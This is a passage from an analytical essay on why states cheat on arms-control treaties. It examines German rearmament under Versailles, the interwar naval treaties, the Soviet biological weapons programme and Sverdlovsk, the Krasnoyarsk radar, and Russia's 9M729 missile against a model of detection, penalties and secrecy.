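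Hitler expanded the programme after he took power in 1933. In March 1935 he disavowed the limits, introduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy objected together in April. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. The limit for submarines, which Versailles had banned, was 45%.

The notes in the U.S. State Department's edition of the treaty describe the agreement as the first of several by which Britain tried to bring other European states into the existing system of naval limits. A limit that Germany accepted might have been more useful than one it was ignoring. But the agreement also made Germany's earlier naval violations legal as far as Britain was concerned, and Germany denounced it less than four years later.

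### Warships that were hard to hide

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. It set a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but not for France and Italy. The treaties had no inspection provisions.

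Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties needed no inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of large warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so rivals had time to notice an extra one and respond before it was ready. In 1932 the British Admiralty told the cabinet that there could be no real doubt about how many ships a country had or the size of their guns.

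The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so monitoring would have required inspections. These raised the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors could also learn about a country's military weaknesses. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how small Britain's stocks of war material were. American officials worried that Japan might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

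A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and some navies exploited this. The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons, and Japan's Myōkō class about 11,000. Some of the excess may have begun as a design error, but a navy that knew the real weight and still declared 10,000 tons was cheating. British officials accepted that spies would miss small excesses like these, but considered them marginal because a large excess would be obvious.

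The Hoover Institution survey is harsher. It says Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union all "bent or broke" the limits of the 1930 treaty or its successor of 1936. But Italy never accepted the 1930 limits, and Japan never joined the 1936 treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom may be right that Japan often broke the naval limits in secret, but how often a country cheats doesn't show how much it gains. Making a cruiser a tenth heavier mattered far less than adding a battleship.

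Sources still disagree about whether Germany's "pocket battleships" exceeded the Versailles limit of 10,000 tons. The U.S. State Department says the ships stayed within the limit, and that welded hulls and other weight savings made room for heavier guns and armour. Koch and colleagues say the ships exceeded the limit.

Japan came to resent the ratio that kept its fleet smaller than those of Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave both treaties, and its obligations ended on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936, which kept the 35,000-ton limit for individual battleships but no longer limited the total size of fleets. It also let a country exceed the treaty's limits if its national security required this.

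In 1938 the three governments concluded that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to give any information, so they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The first of the new Japanese ships, the *Yamato*, displaced more than 60,000. Building it did not violate a treaty, because Japan had already left. But the case shows that a secretive government could hide the size of even a very large ship, though not the fact that it was building one.

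### The five conditions in the two cases

The military value of the weapons does not explain why Germany cheated while the naval powers mostly complied. Battleships were among the most prized weapons of the 1920s, yet the naval powers mostly kept to their limits on them. Germany's violations had little immediate military effect and mattered because Germany could later build a larger force from them.

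Civilian cover helped Germany a great deal with aircraft, but much less with tanks and submarines. An inspector who saw a tank would have recognized it even if Germany called it a tractor. For tanks and submarines, Germany relied on foreign territory, where the Allies had no right to inspect. A state with willing partners abroad may therefore not need civilian cover to hide a banned activity from inspectors.

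The evidence on whether closed political systems are more likely to cheat is mixed. Weimar Germany had a free press and an elected parliament, and its secrets leaked repeatedly, but it could still cheat because its army was closed to outside scrutiny. Among the naval powers, fascist Italy exceeded its cruiser limit, but too few countries took part to conclude much about dictatorships in general.

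Low expected penalties explain Germany's cheating well. Germany made concessions when occupation seemed likely, and had less reason to once the Allies stopped threatening to occupy it. By contrast, other countries would probably have noticed extra Japanese battleships, and the United States could have outbuilt Japan in response. Japan could also leave the naval treaties legally by giving notice, whereas Versailles had no withdrawal clause.

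A low chance of detection is the best-supported explanation for cheating, because it helps to explain which rules a country broke as well as which countries cheated. In the 1920s the German navy kept to the main limits on the number and size of its surface ships while it secretly developed submarines and trained pilots. Japan kept to its limits on capital ships but built cruisers that were too heavy. Both countries hid the breaches that outsiders would have had the most trouble detecting. The German example is weaker evidence, though, because Germany could hardly have afforded a large fleet in those years anyway.

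The two cases also differ because Germany accepted the Versailles limits under duress, while the naval powers negotiated their own. Duress probably explains much of Germany's desire to cheat, but it applied to all of the Versailles limits, so it cannot explain why the German navy cheated on submarines and not on the number of its battleships.

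## The Soviet biological weapons programme

When the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, its leaders were already planning to break it. They had approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme that the treaty would outlaw. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts it between 1969 and 1971.

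The programme began in 1928, when no treaty forbade a state to develop or hold biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated a text that left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

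Neither government gave up much by signing. The United States had already renounced biological weapons for its own reasons, so the Soviet Union would have gained little by complying. A deal with so little reward for compliance and so little monitoring would not hold in Coe and Vaynman's model.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded the programme

Russia has still not released the documents from the time of the decision. Zilinskas relies mainly on scientists and managers from the programme's civilian branch, who knew their own work well but lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership had ordered it. Much of the evidence about motive is therefore second-hand.

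According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in the programme, its results in the late 1960s were so poor that the military command considered shutting it down. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

Zilinskas credits two men with reviving the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had risen quickly in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. He knew that Western biologists were learning to alter genes and that Soviet biologists were falling behind. Around 1970 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed the new techniques for biological weapons, and proposed an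 effort on the scale of the Soviet nuclear project. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a biologist who later defected. He had heard about the memorandum from friends in the Academy but had not read it.

Ovchinnikov supposedly said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in biological weapons and used them to gain influence and money for his field. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute also says Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to act, but describes the work as "biosecurity".

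The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since 1954 and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. His task was easier because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, disliked military matters and left most of them to the defence ministry. Once officials heard that Brezhnev favoured a project, they usually carried it out without asking questions, so a few well-placed advocates could win approval for a very large programme.

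The weapons' military value is less clear. Former scientists guessed that the armed forces might have used them against the survivors of a nuclear war, against ports and airfields behind enemy lines, or against China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border in 1969, and Soviet planners worried about the size of China's population. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of starting epidemics in North America after a nuclear exchange may also have helped persuade generals. However, Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet Union built could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

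In the early 1990s an American team interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in its two volumes of results. Zilinskas plausibly attributes this omission to extreme secrecy, but we would also expect it if biological weapons had little place in Soviet war plans.

Participants also describe a belief that the United States was cheating. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Its officers told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists dismissed this as a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the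 visit had been superficial.

The United States had itself encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. No such programme existed, although the CIA kept a small stock of toxins against Nixon's orders. The White House and the CIA found out about the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

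Historians are unsure how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the programme that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book, says the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and senior scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These judgements are compatible if the deception influenced which weapons the Soviet Union built rather than whether it built any. Leitenberg adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception. But those papers date from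 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made around 1971.

Competition with the United States was one motive for the Soviet programme even before the treaty existed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, which was active and legal at the time.

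### Civilian cover and secrecy

A secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that began work in 1974 and took orders from a directorate of the General Staff. Soviet industry already used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein, so new laboratories and factories for vaccines and drugs did not look unusual. Some of the civilian work was genuine. Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, and scientists doing unclassified research benefited from the investment the weapons programme had attracted.

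The defence, health and agriculture ministries ran other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to begin large-scale production if a major war with the United States seemed likely. In peacetime, a visitor to such a plant might have found little that a civilian factory lacked. Common estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000, but outsiders cannot check them against Soviet records.

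The programme was more secret than even the nuclear programme. Zilinskas explains that the Soviet Union could legally have nuclear weapons, whereas biological weapons were about to become illegal. Staff needed a special clearance, which very few officials held at first. Even Biopreparat's managers were not told how the armed forces intended to use the weapons, and they learned some of what they knew from casual conversations with military colleagues. Secrecy also kept Soviet leaders badly informed. According to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, including Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985.

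### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military facility there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and spores escaped into the air. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. They later reported 96 cases and 66 deaths, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, a later paper on detecting outbreaks, gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

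The United States concluded that the spores had come from a biological weapons facility. Some Western scientists doubted this, because anthrax mainly affects livestock and people sometimes catch it from infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Meselson took a team to the city to interview survivors and the families of the dead. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly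 before the first people fell ill.

Contaminated meat is unlikely to have produced a line of victims downwind of a military laboratory, and the study largely settled where the spores came from. It could not establish what the military intended to use them for, so even after a leak was proven, the Soviet Union could claim that its research was defensive and therefore legal. The false story about meat had also worked for more than a decade, because outsiders could not disprove it without access to the city, which the Soviet government controlled.

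### Defectors, private pressure and an admission

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 (in October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). He told British officials about a programme roughly ten times larger than Western governments had suspected.

Britain and the United States responded in private, jointly asking the Soviet government in March 1990 to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, without success. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied its existence to President George Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state.

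The Politburo discussed the programme as early as November 1986, when it considered a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. Destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Gorbachev may have been unable to go further. The military was misleading him, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and by early 1991 he depended on hardliners. But he also personally denied the programme, so being misled does not fully explain his conduct.

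After the programme was exposed, the Soviet military faced only a series of private complaints from the West, a much milder response than the American one to the Krasnoyarsk radar. The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reports that the United States told the Soviet Union that new agreements on nuclear and missile defence forces would be impossible until it dealt with the radar. The United States did not make ending the biological weapons programme a similar condition, and it signed a major treaty on nuclear forces with Gorbachev in July 1991. Western leaders had good reasons to avoid weakening him, since he was accepting a reunified Germany and large arms reductions.

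Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Leitenberg says the United States forced him to. Yeltsin promised to end the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither.

Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States the same year and took the name Ken Alibek. He had been more senior than Pasechnik, and his account supported Pasechnik's claims about the programme's size. Some of his other claims are less well supported. He described plans to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such warheads.

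Information from further defectors convinced Britain and the United States that the work was continuing. In September 1992 they persuaded Russia to sign a joint statement that promised access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators obstructed the talks from 1993 until the three governments gave up in 1996. Western experts got into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites through aid programmes, which paid to convert the sites to civilian work and so gave the institutes a reason to admit the experts. The three main military laboratories remained closed.

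The U.S. State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* asserts that Russia still has an offensive programme and violates the BWC. It says the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia. Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the annual declarations that BWC parties agreed to make, and in 2024 it continued an expensive renovation of an institute that once worked on viruses as weapons. It also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This public evidence is mostly indirect. The renovation would also suit defensive research, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders had no way of knowing what the closed laboratories were doing. Russia denies that even the Soviet programme was offensive, although Yeltsin had admitted that it was.

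### The five conditions, and a possible sixth

The case is only weak evidence that high military value is a condition for cheating. Some officers wanted to end the programme shortly before it expanded, and scientists seem to have promoted it partly for reasons unrelated to war. The evidence better supports the claim that a few people with access to Brezhnev convinced the leadership that the weapons might become valuable.

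Civilian cover made the programme much easier to hide, although its most secret military laboratories had little of it and relied on guards and closed gates. The United States and Britain could also have used their large pharmaceutical industries as cover, but there is no good evidence that either ran an offensive programme after 1972. Cover therefore seems to have affected a government's ability to cheat more than its desire to.

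The Soviet political system allowed the programme to stay secret. Journalists exposed Weimar Germany's secret rearmament while it was under way, but no Soviet newspaper could have investigated Biopreparat. The KGB could remove hospital records after an outbreak that killed dozens of people in a large city. It is less clear that the closed system caused the original decision, but it probably helped, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov did not have to defend their claims about American weapons before a parliament or independent experts.

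The Soviet leadership had good reason to expect to escape detection, because the BWC provided for no inspections. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision, though he infers this from the circumstances rather than from minutes of a meeting. The leadership also had reason to expect light penalties, because the Soviet Union could veto any action by the UN Security Council. The penalties were mild even after Sverdlovsk and Pasechnik's defection.

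Belief that a rival is cheating may be a sixth condition. A government that thinks the other side is already breaking an agreement sees less to lose if the agreement collapses, and more danger in being the only one to comply. The belief could cause a violation even if it is false. But it counts as a cause only if the people who decided to violate the agreement already held it. The KGB's briefings to scientists came after the programme had expanded, and may have served mainly to motivate staff.

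The top leadership may not have been sincere. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the United States had given up its biological weapons, even if they did not tell others. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992. A government that feared American cheating would also have had reason to want inspections, but the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty without them. That last point is not decisive, because Soviet leaders disliked foreign inspectors whatever they believed about the United States.

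The belief that the United States had a secret programme seems more convincing as an explanation of why so many people took part. Alibek wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that he had held this belief until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a programme. If his account is honest, someone near the top of Biopreparat believed this for years, and a visit helped to change his mind. On this evidence, suspicion of a rival helped to sustain the Soviet programme and may have helped its advocates to win approval. It does not yet merit as much weight as weak detection or low penalties, because the leadership might well have gone ahead without it.

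Inspections can reassure a suspicious government as well as expose a dishonest one, but they are less able to do either when weapons work can be hidden at civilian sites. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials have long claimed that the United States moved its weapons work into universities and companies. Visits to a few former military sites cannot disprove that. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made a similar accusation in April 2026. He said, without offering documentary proof, that the United States and its allies were violating the BWC through more than 300 medical laboratories around the world. Without inspectors, a state that complies with the BWC has no accepted way to prove such a charge false.

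## The Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's 9M729 missile

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme partly because satellites cannot see what a laboratory is growing. Large radars and missile tests are much easier to observe from outside, but Moscow broke treaties that covered these too. Around 1979 it decided to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk, a location the ABM Treaty prohibited. About 25 years later, according to American intelligence, Russia began to develop a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Both cases test the claim that states cheat only where detection is unlikely.

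### Why the Soviet Union built the radar inland

The Krasnoyarsk radar broke both parts of the ABM Treaty's rule that new early-warning radars must be on a country's periphery and face outward. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia. Its receiver building was about 270 feet (82 metres) tall, according to Koch and colleagues.

In 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet network for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles. Former Soviet officials say that planners first chose a site at Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the radar would have been legal. But building on Norilsk's permafrost would have been slow and expensive, and the site lacked the necessary road and rail links. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* adds that planners also rejected Yakutsk, after a similar radar begun in 1974 at Pechora, in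 the Arctic, proved difficult to build.

Much of this account comes from Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who took part in Cold War arms control talks. They say the government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site would break the treaty, but expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical violation. Former officials have an obvious reason to say the aim was to save money rather than to prepare a nationwide missile defence, and Koch and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the real motive. Saving money does fit the reported decision, though. The Politburo approved a joint proposal from the defence ministry, the radio-electronics ministry and the commission that oversaw military industry, the bodies that would have had to build and run a station in the Arctic.

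The Soviet Union could also have covered the gap legally. The September 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* says that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job. If so, the violation saved the Soviet Union only money and trouble.

### Discovery and admission

American analysts found the radar in July 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) credits the discovery to a satellite on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union. Construction had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, so although the enormous building site was almost certain to be found eventually, the United States had missed it for a year or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that analysts had no reason to search that region closely.

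When American delegates raised the radar in the treaty's joint commission, the Soviet side replied that the radar would track objects in space. The treaty did not limit space-tracking radars. The Soviet side also said that nobody could judge whether the radar complied until it began operating. During the treaty negotiations, the United States had asked for the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet Union had refused both.

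The radar's design made the Soviet explanation hard to believe. Its face pointed towards the horizon, it could not detect objects directly overhead, and it was far larger than a space-tracking radar needs to be. Even critics of the Reagan administration's policy on Soviet compliance rejected the explanation.

Some Soviet officials privately agreed with them. Vitaly Katayev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry, and his papers are the main new source for Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* In December 1986 he wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, signed a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed stopping work at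 Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States took similar measures at its radar site in Britain and agreed to talks on its own radars. The Soviet Union said that the British site and an American radar in Greenland were illegal. As a last resort, the officials proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

The United States answered that it was modernising old radars, as the treaty allowed, and that the Krasnoyarsk radar had to be dismantled. Soviet officials continued to defend the radar in public while they sought something in return for giving it up. In July 1988, the foreign ministry's chief arms control expert still said it was for tracking space objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That September, Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international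 centre for peaceful space research.

He gave up a year later and promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it was a clear violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he acknowledged that the leadership had known this for some time. He also blamed the military and claimed that political leaders had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues find this claim unbelievable, since the Politburo had approved the site and American officials had been complaining about it since before Gorbachev took power. Katayev's note is further evidence against the claim, because it shows the party's own staff understood the problem almost three years before Shevardnadze spoke.

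### How much the radar was worth

American agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. Some Pentagon officials thought the Soviet Union had chosen the site for battle management, or directing interceptors against incoming warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (March 1985) reported that the radar would be able to run missile defence for much of Soviet Asia. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 found it ill suited to battle management and concluded that it was for early warning.

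The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, from April 1985, took the middle position that the radar might survive an attack long enough to help protect a significant number of Soviet missiles, but could not protect cities. The ABM Treaty's drafters had also made sure that this kind of cheating would be visible long before it mattered militarily, and the United States did find the radar years before it could operate. American officials still had reason to worry about an unfinished radar. The Soviet Union could build and store interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but a radar would take five to seven years, so it was the best early sign of a nationwide defence.

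The United States never devised a penalty for the radar itself. In May 1986 Reagan responded to Soviet violations generally by ending his policy of observing the limits in SALT II, which the United States had signed but not ratified. In March 1987 his administration called compliance with existing agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but it signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The United States was firmer about START, the later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the two countries signed in 1991, after the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle the radar. The Soviet planners of 1979 were therefore roughly right about the immediate punishment, but they did not foresee that American governments would keep demanding the radar's destruction for six years.

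### One missile, two launchers

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not those launched from ships and aircraft. A country could test ship- and air-launched missiles from land if it used a fixed launcher that was only for tests and looked different from an operational one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A missile with enough fuel to fly a banned distance was therefore illegal on a ground launcher, even if it had flown only short distances from one.

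American officials say Russia used the testing rule to hide a banned missile, the 9M729. In a November 2018 briefing, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s. By his account, Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval or air-launched missile. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly beyond the 500-kilometre limit.

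The missile's designer, the Novator bureau, was working on similar cruise missiles at the same time, and Russia tested permitted missiles at the same site. Coats thought Russia had probably counted on this as cover. The cover worked for several years. The United States knew of cruise missile tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that it initially had no reason to assume they were illegal. Analysts learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Members of Congress suspected that the delay was also due to the Obama administration keeping quiet to protect its arms control agenda. The administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the charge public in July 2014.

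### Russia's denial

Russia denied everything and asked for more details, which Coats interpreted as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. Russian officials did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States published its designation in late 2017. From then on they said that the missile's range was legal and that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres.

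Russia also accused the United States of using banned missiles as targets in missile defence tests, flying armed drones that counted as cruise missiles, and putting launchers in Romania and Poland that could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The Pentagon reviewed these programmes and found no violation. In January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that it could not convert the Romanian launchers. American officials refused because an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. Russia still showed the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés, but this gave even less evidence of the missile's range.

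The United States published little of its evidence, and some independent experts were unconvinced. *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation* (Bodner, 2017) quotes Pavel Podvig, who was fairly confident that this was not "a blatant, deliberate violation". He thought Russia might read the treaty differently, or that its military might have neglected the legal side. One innocent explanation was that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher to save money. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, rejected this explanation in a post on Arms Control Wonk (2015), pointing out that the missile had an army designation and its own launcher. He added that the INF Treaty had required the United States to destroy a very similar weapon, the ground-launched version of its Tomahawk naval missile.

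Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since strengthened the American case. Ukrainian prosecutors say that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Lewis and analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, examined photographs of debris and thought it probably came from a 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, so a flight in 2025 does not prove what it could do in 2015. But if its maximum range really was 480 kilometres, it would have needed substantial changes to fly more than twice as far.

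### Why Russia might have cheated

Russian officials had complained for years that their neighbours could own missiles that Russia could not. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces the complaint to 2005, when the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out the United States about a Russian withdrawal from the treaty. In 2007 Ivanov told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted such missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia also proposed that year that other countries join the treaty, but none did.

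The neighbours' missiles explain why Russia wanted to escape the ban, but not why it did so secretly, since it could have left the treaty with six months' notice. Coats also thought Russia had designed the new missiles to strike military and economic targets in Europe. Russia may have wanted them for both purposes.

Russian leaders also doubted that the treaty was worth keeping. Weitz (2015) writes in *Moscow and INF* that Vladimir Putin and other officials saw it as one of several unequal agreements that Moscow had accepted from weakness. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States 846. When the United States planned missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic in 2007, Putin threatened to leave the treaty so that he could target the sites. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, the INF Treaty was negotiated, and the Soviet government signed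 it willingly. Russia's sense of having been forced into it seems to have grown later, as its relations with NATO worsened.

In *Krasnoyarsk*, Krepon (2019) suggests that the Soviet decision on the radar may help explain the later decision on the missile. In both cases, Moscow may have let a useful military project go ahead without giving the treaty much weight. Putting a similar missile on a truck would have been a small step for a design bureau that already made naval cruise missiles. According to Weitz, American officials who dealt with Russia also believed that few Russians had known about the programme at first. Bureaucratic momentum could explain how the project started, but it doesn't explain the testing well because, if Coats was right, somebody understood the treaty well enough to design the tests around it.

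Schneider, in *Arms Control*, argues that cheating served Russia better than withdrawal because the United States would keep complying while the treaty lasted. Coats likewise thought Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained. Weitz raises the possibility that Russia instead wanted to provoke the United States into leaving, so that Washington would get the blame. Cheating would have suited Russia under either theory, as long as it could accept the United States either staying in the treaty or leaving.

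The expectation that the United States would stay in the treaty fits Russia's conduct after 2014 better than its decision to start the programme. Russia began work on the missile only a few years after the United States had left the ABM Treaty, so it had recent evidence that Washington would leave an agreement it disliked. But in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of cheating and then stayed in the treaty for another five years, which gave Russia little reason to stop.

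### The end of the treaty

Barack Obama wrote to Putin in July 2014 to propose talks, and officials met that September without result. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016, also without progress. The next month, according to American officials, Russia deployed the missile. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced that, under a new strategy, it would keep negotiating, impose economic measures on the companies involved and begin research on an American ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research as long as the United States did not test or build the missile.

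In October 2018 Donald Trump said the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. Both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Russia then said that it would not deploy missiles of this range, although the United States had already accused it of fielding several battalions of them. Russia cancelled this moratorium on 4 August 2025, according to *The Moratorium That Was None* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia objected to American weapons that the treaty would have restricted, such as the Precision Strike Missile, which the United States tested beyond 499 kilometres in 2021. The US Army is also seeking another mobile launcher for Tomahawk missiles. According to Ukrainian officials, Russia used the 9M729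 against their country two times in 2022, then launched 23 more from August to October 2025. Since November 2024 Russia has also used the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that the treaty would have banned.

### The five conditions in the two cases

Neither case supports the idea that states cheat only for weapons of high military value. Early warning mattered to the Soviet Union, but it could have built a legal system by spending more. The 9M729 fits the idea somewhat better, because mobile launchers on land are cheaper and easier to hide than ships or bombers. But Russia could already strike Europe with missiles from ships and bombers, and the American defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

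Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia could hide its violation behind much civilian activity. Each relied instead on a permitted activity similar to the banned one: space tracking for the radar, and tests of naval or air-launched missiles for the 9M729. Russia had much better cover, because anyone who understood radars could see that Krasnoyarsk was not built for space tracking. Drafters of an agreement therefore need to consider how military exceptions, as well as civilian industries, could hide violations.

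Satellites could see the radar, but the closed political system let the Soviet government keep up an explanation that its own staff did not believe. The Soviet Union admitted the violation when Gorbachev was opening up the political system and wanted better relations with the West. Russia became more closed under Putin and has never admitted that the 9M729 broke the treaty. These cases suggest that closed governments can deny a violation for longer, but two cases from the same country cannot show whether such governments are more inclined to cheat.

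Both cases are consistent with a government expecting only a low penalty for cheating. The evidence is stronger for Krasnoyarsk, where Soviet participants say the government expected a mild response. For the 9M729, the evidence is mostly what Americans have inferred from Russia's behaviour.

If Savel'yev and Detinov described the government's expectations honestly, Krasnoyarsk is an exception to the claim that states cheat only where detection is unlikely. The 9M729 is a less clear exception. Russia must have known that the United States would see some of the launches, but it arranged the tests so that each would look legal, and Weitz thinks it may have hoped to avoid early discovery. The relevant probability in Coe and Vaynman's model is that of the other side recognising a breach, which can be low even when satellites can see the weapon.

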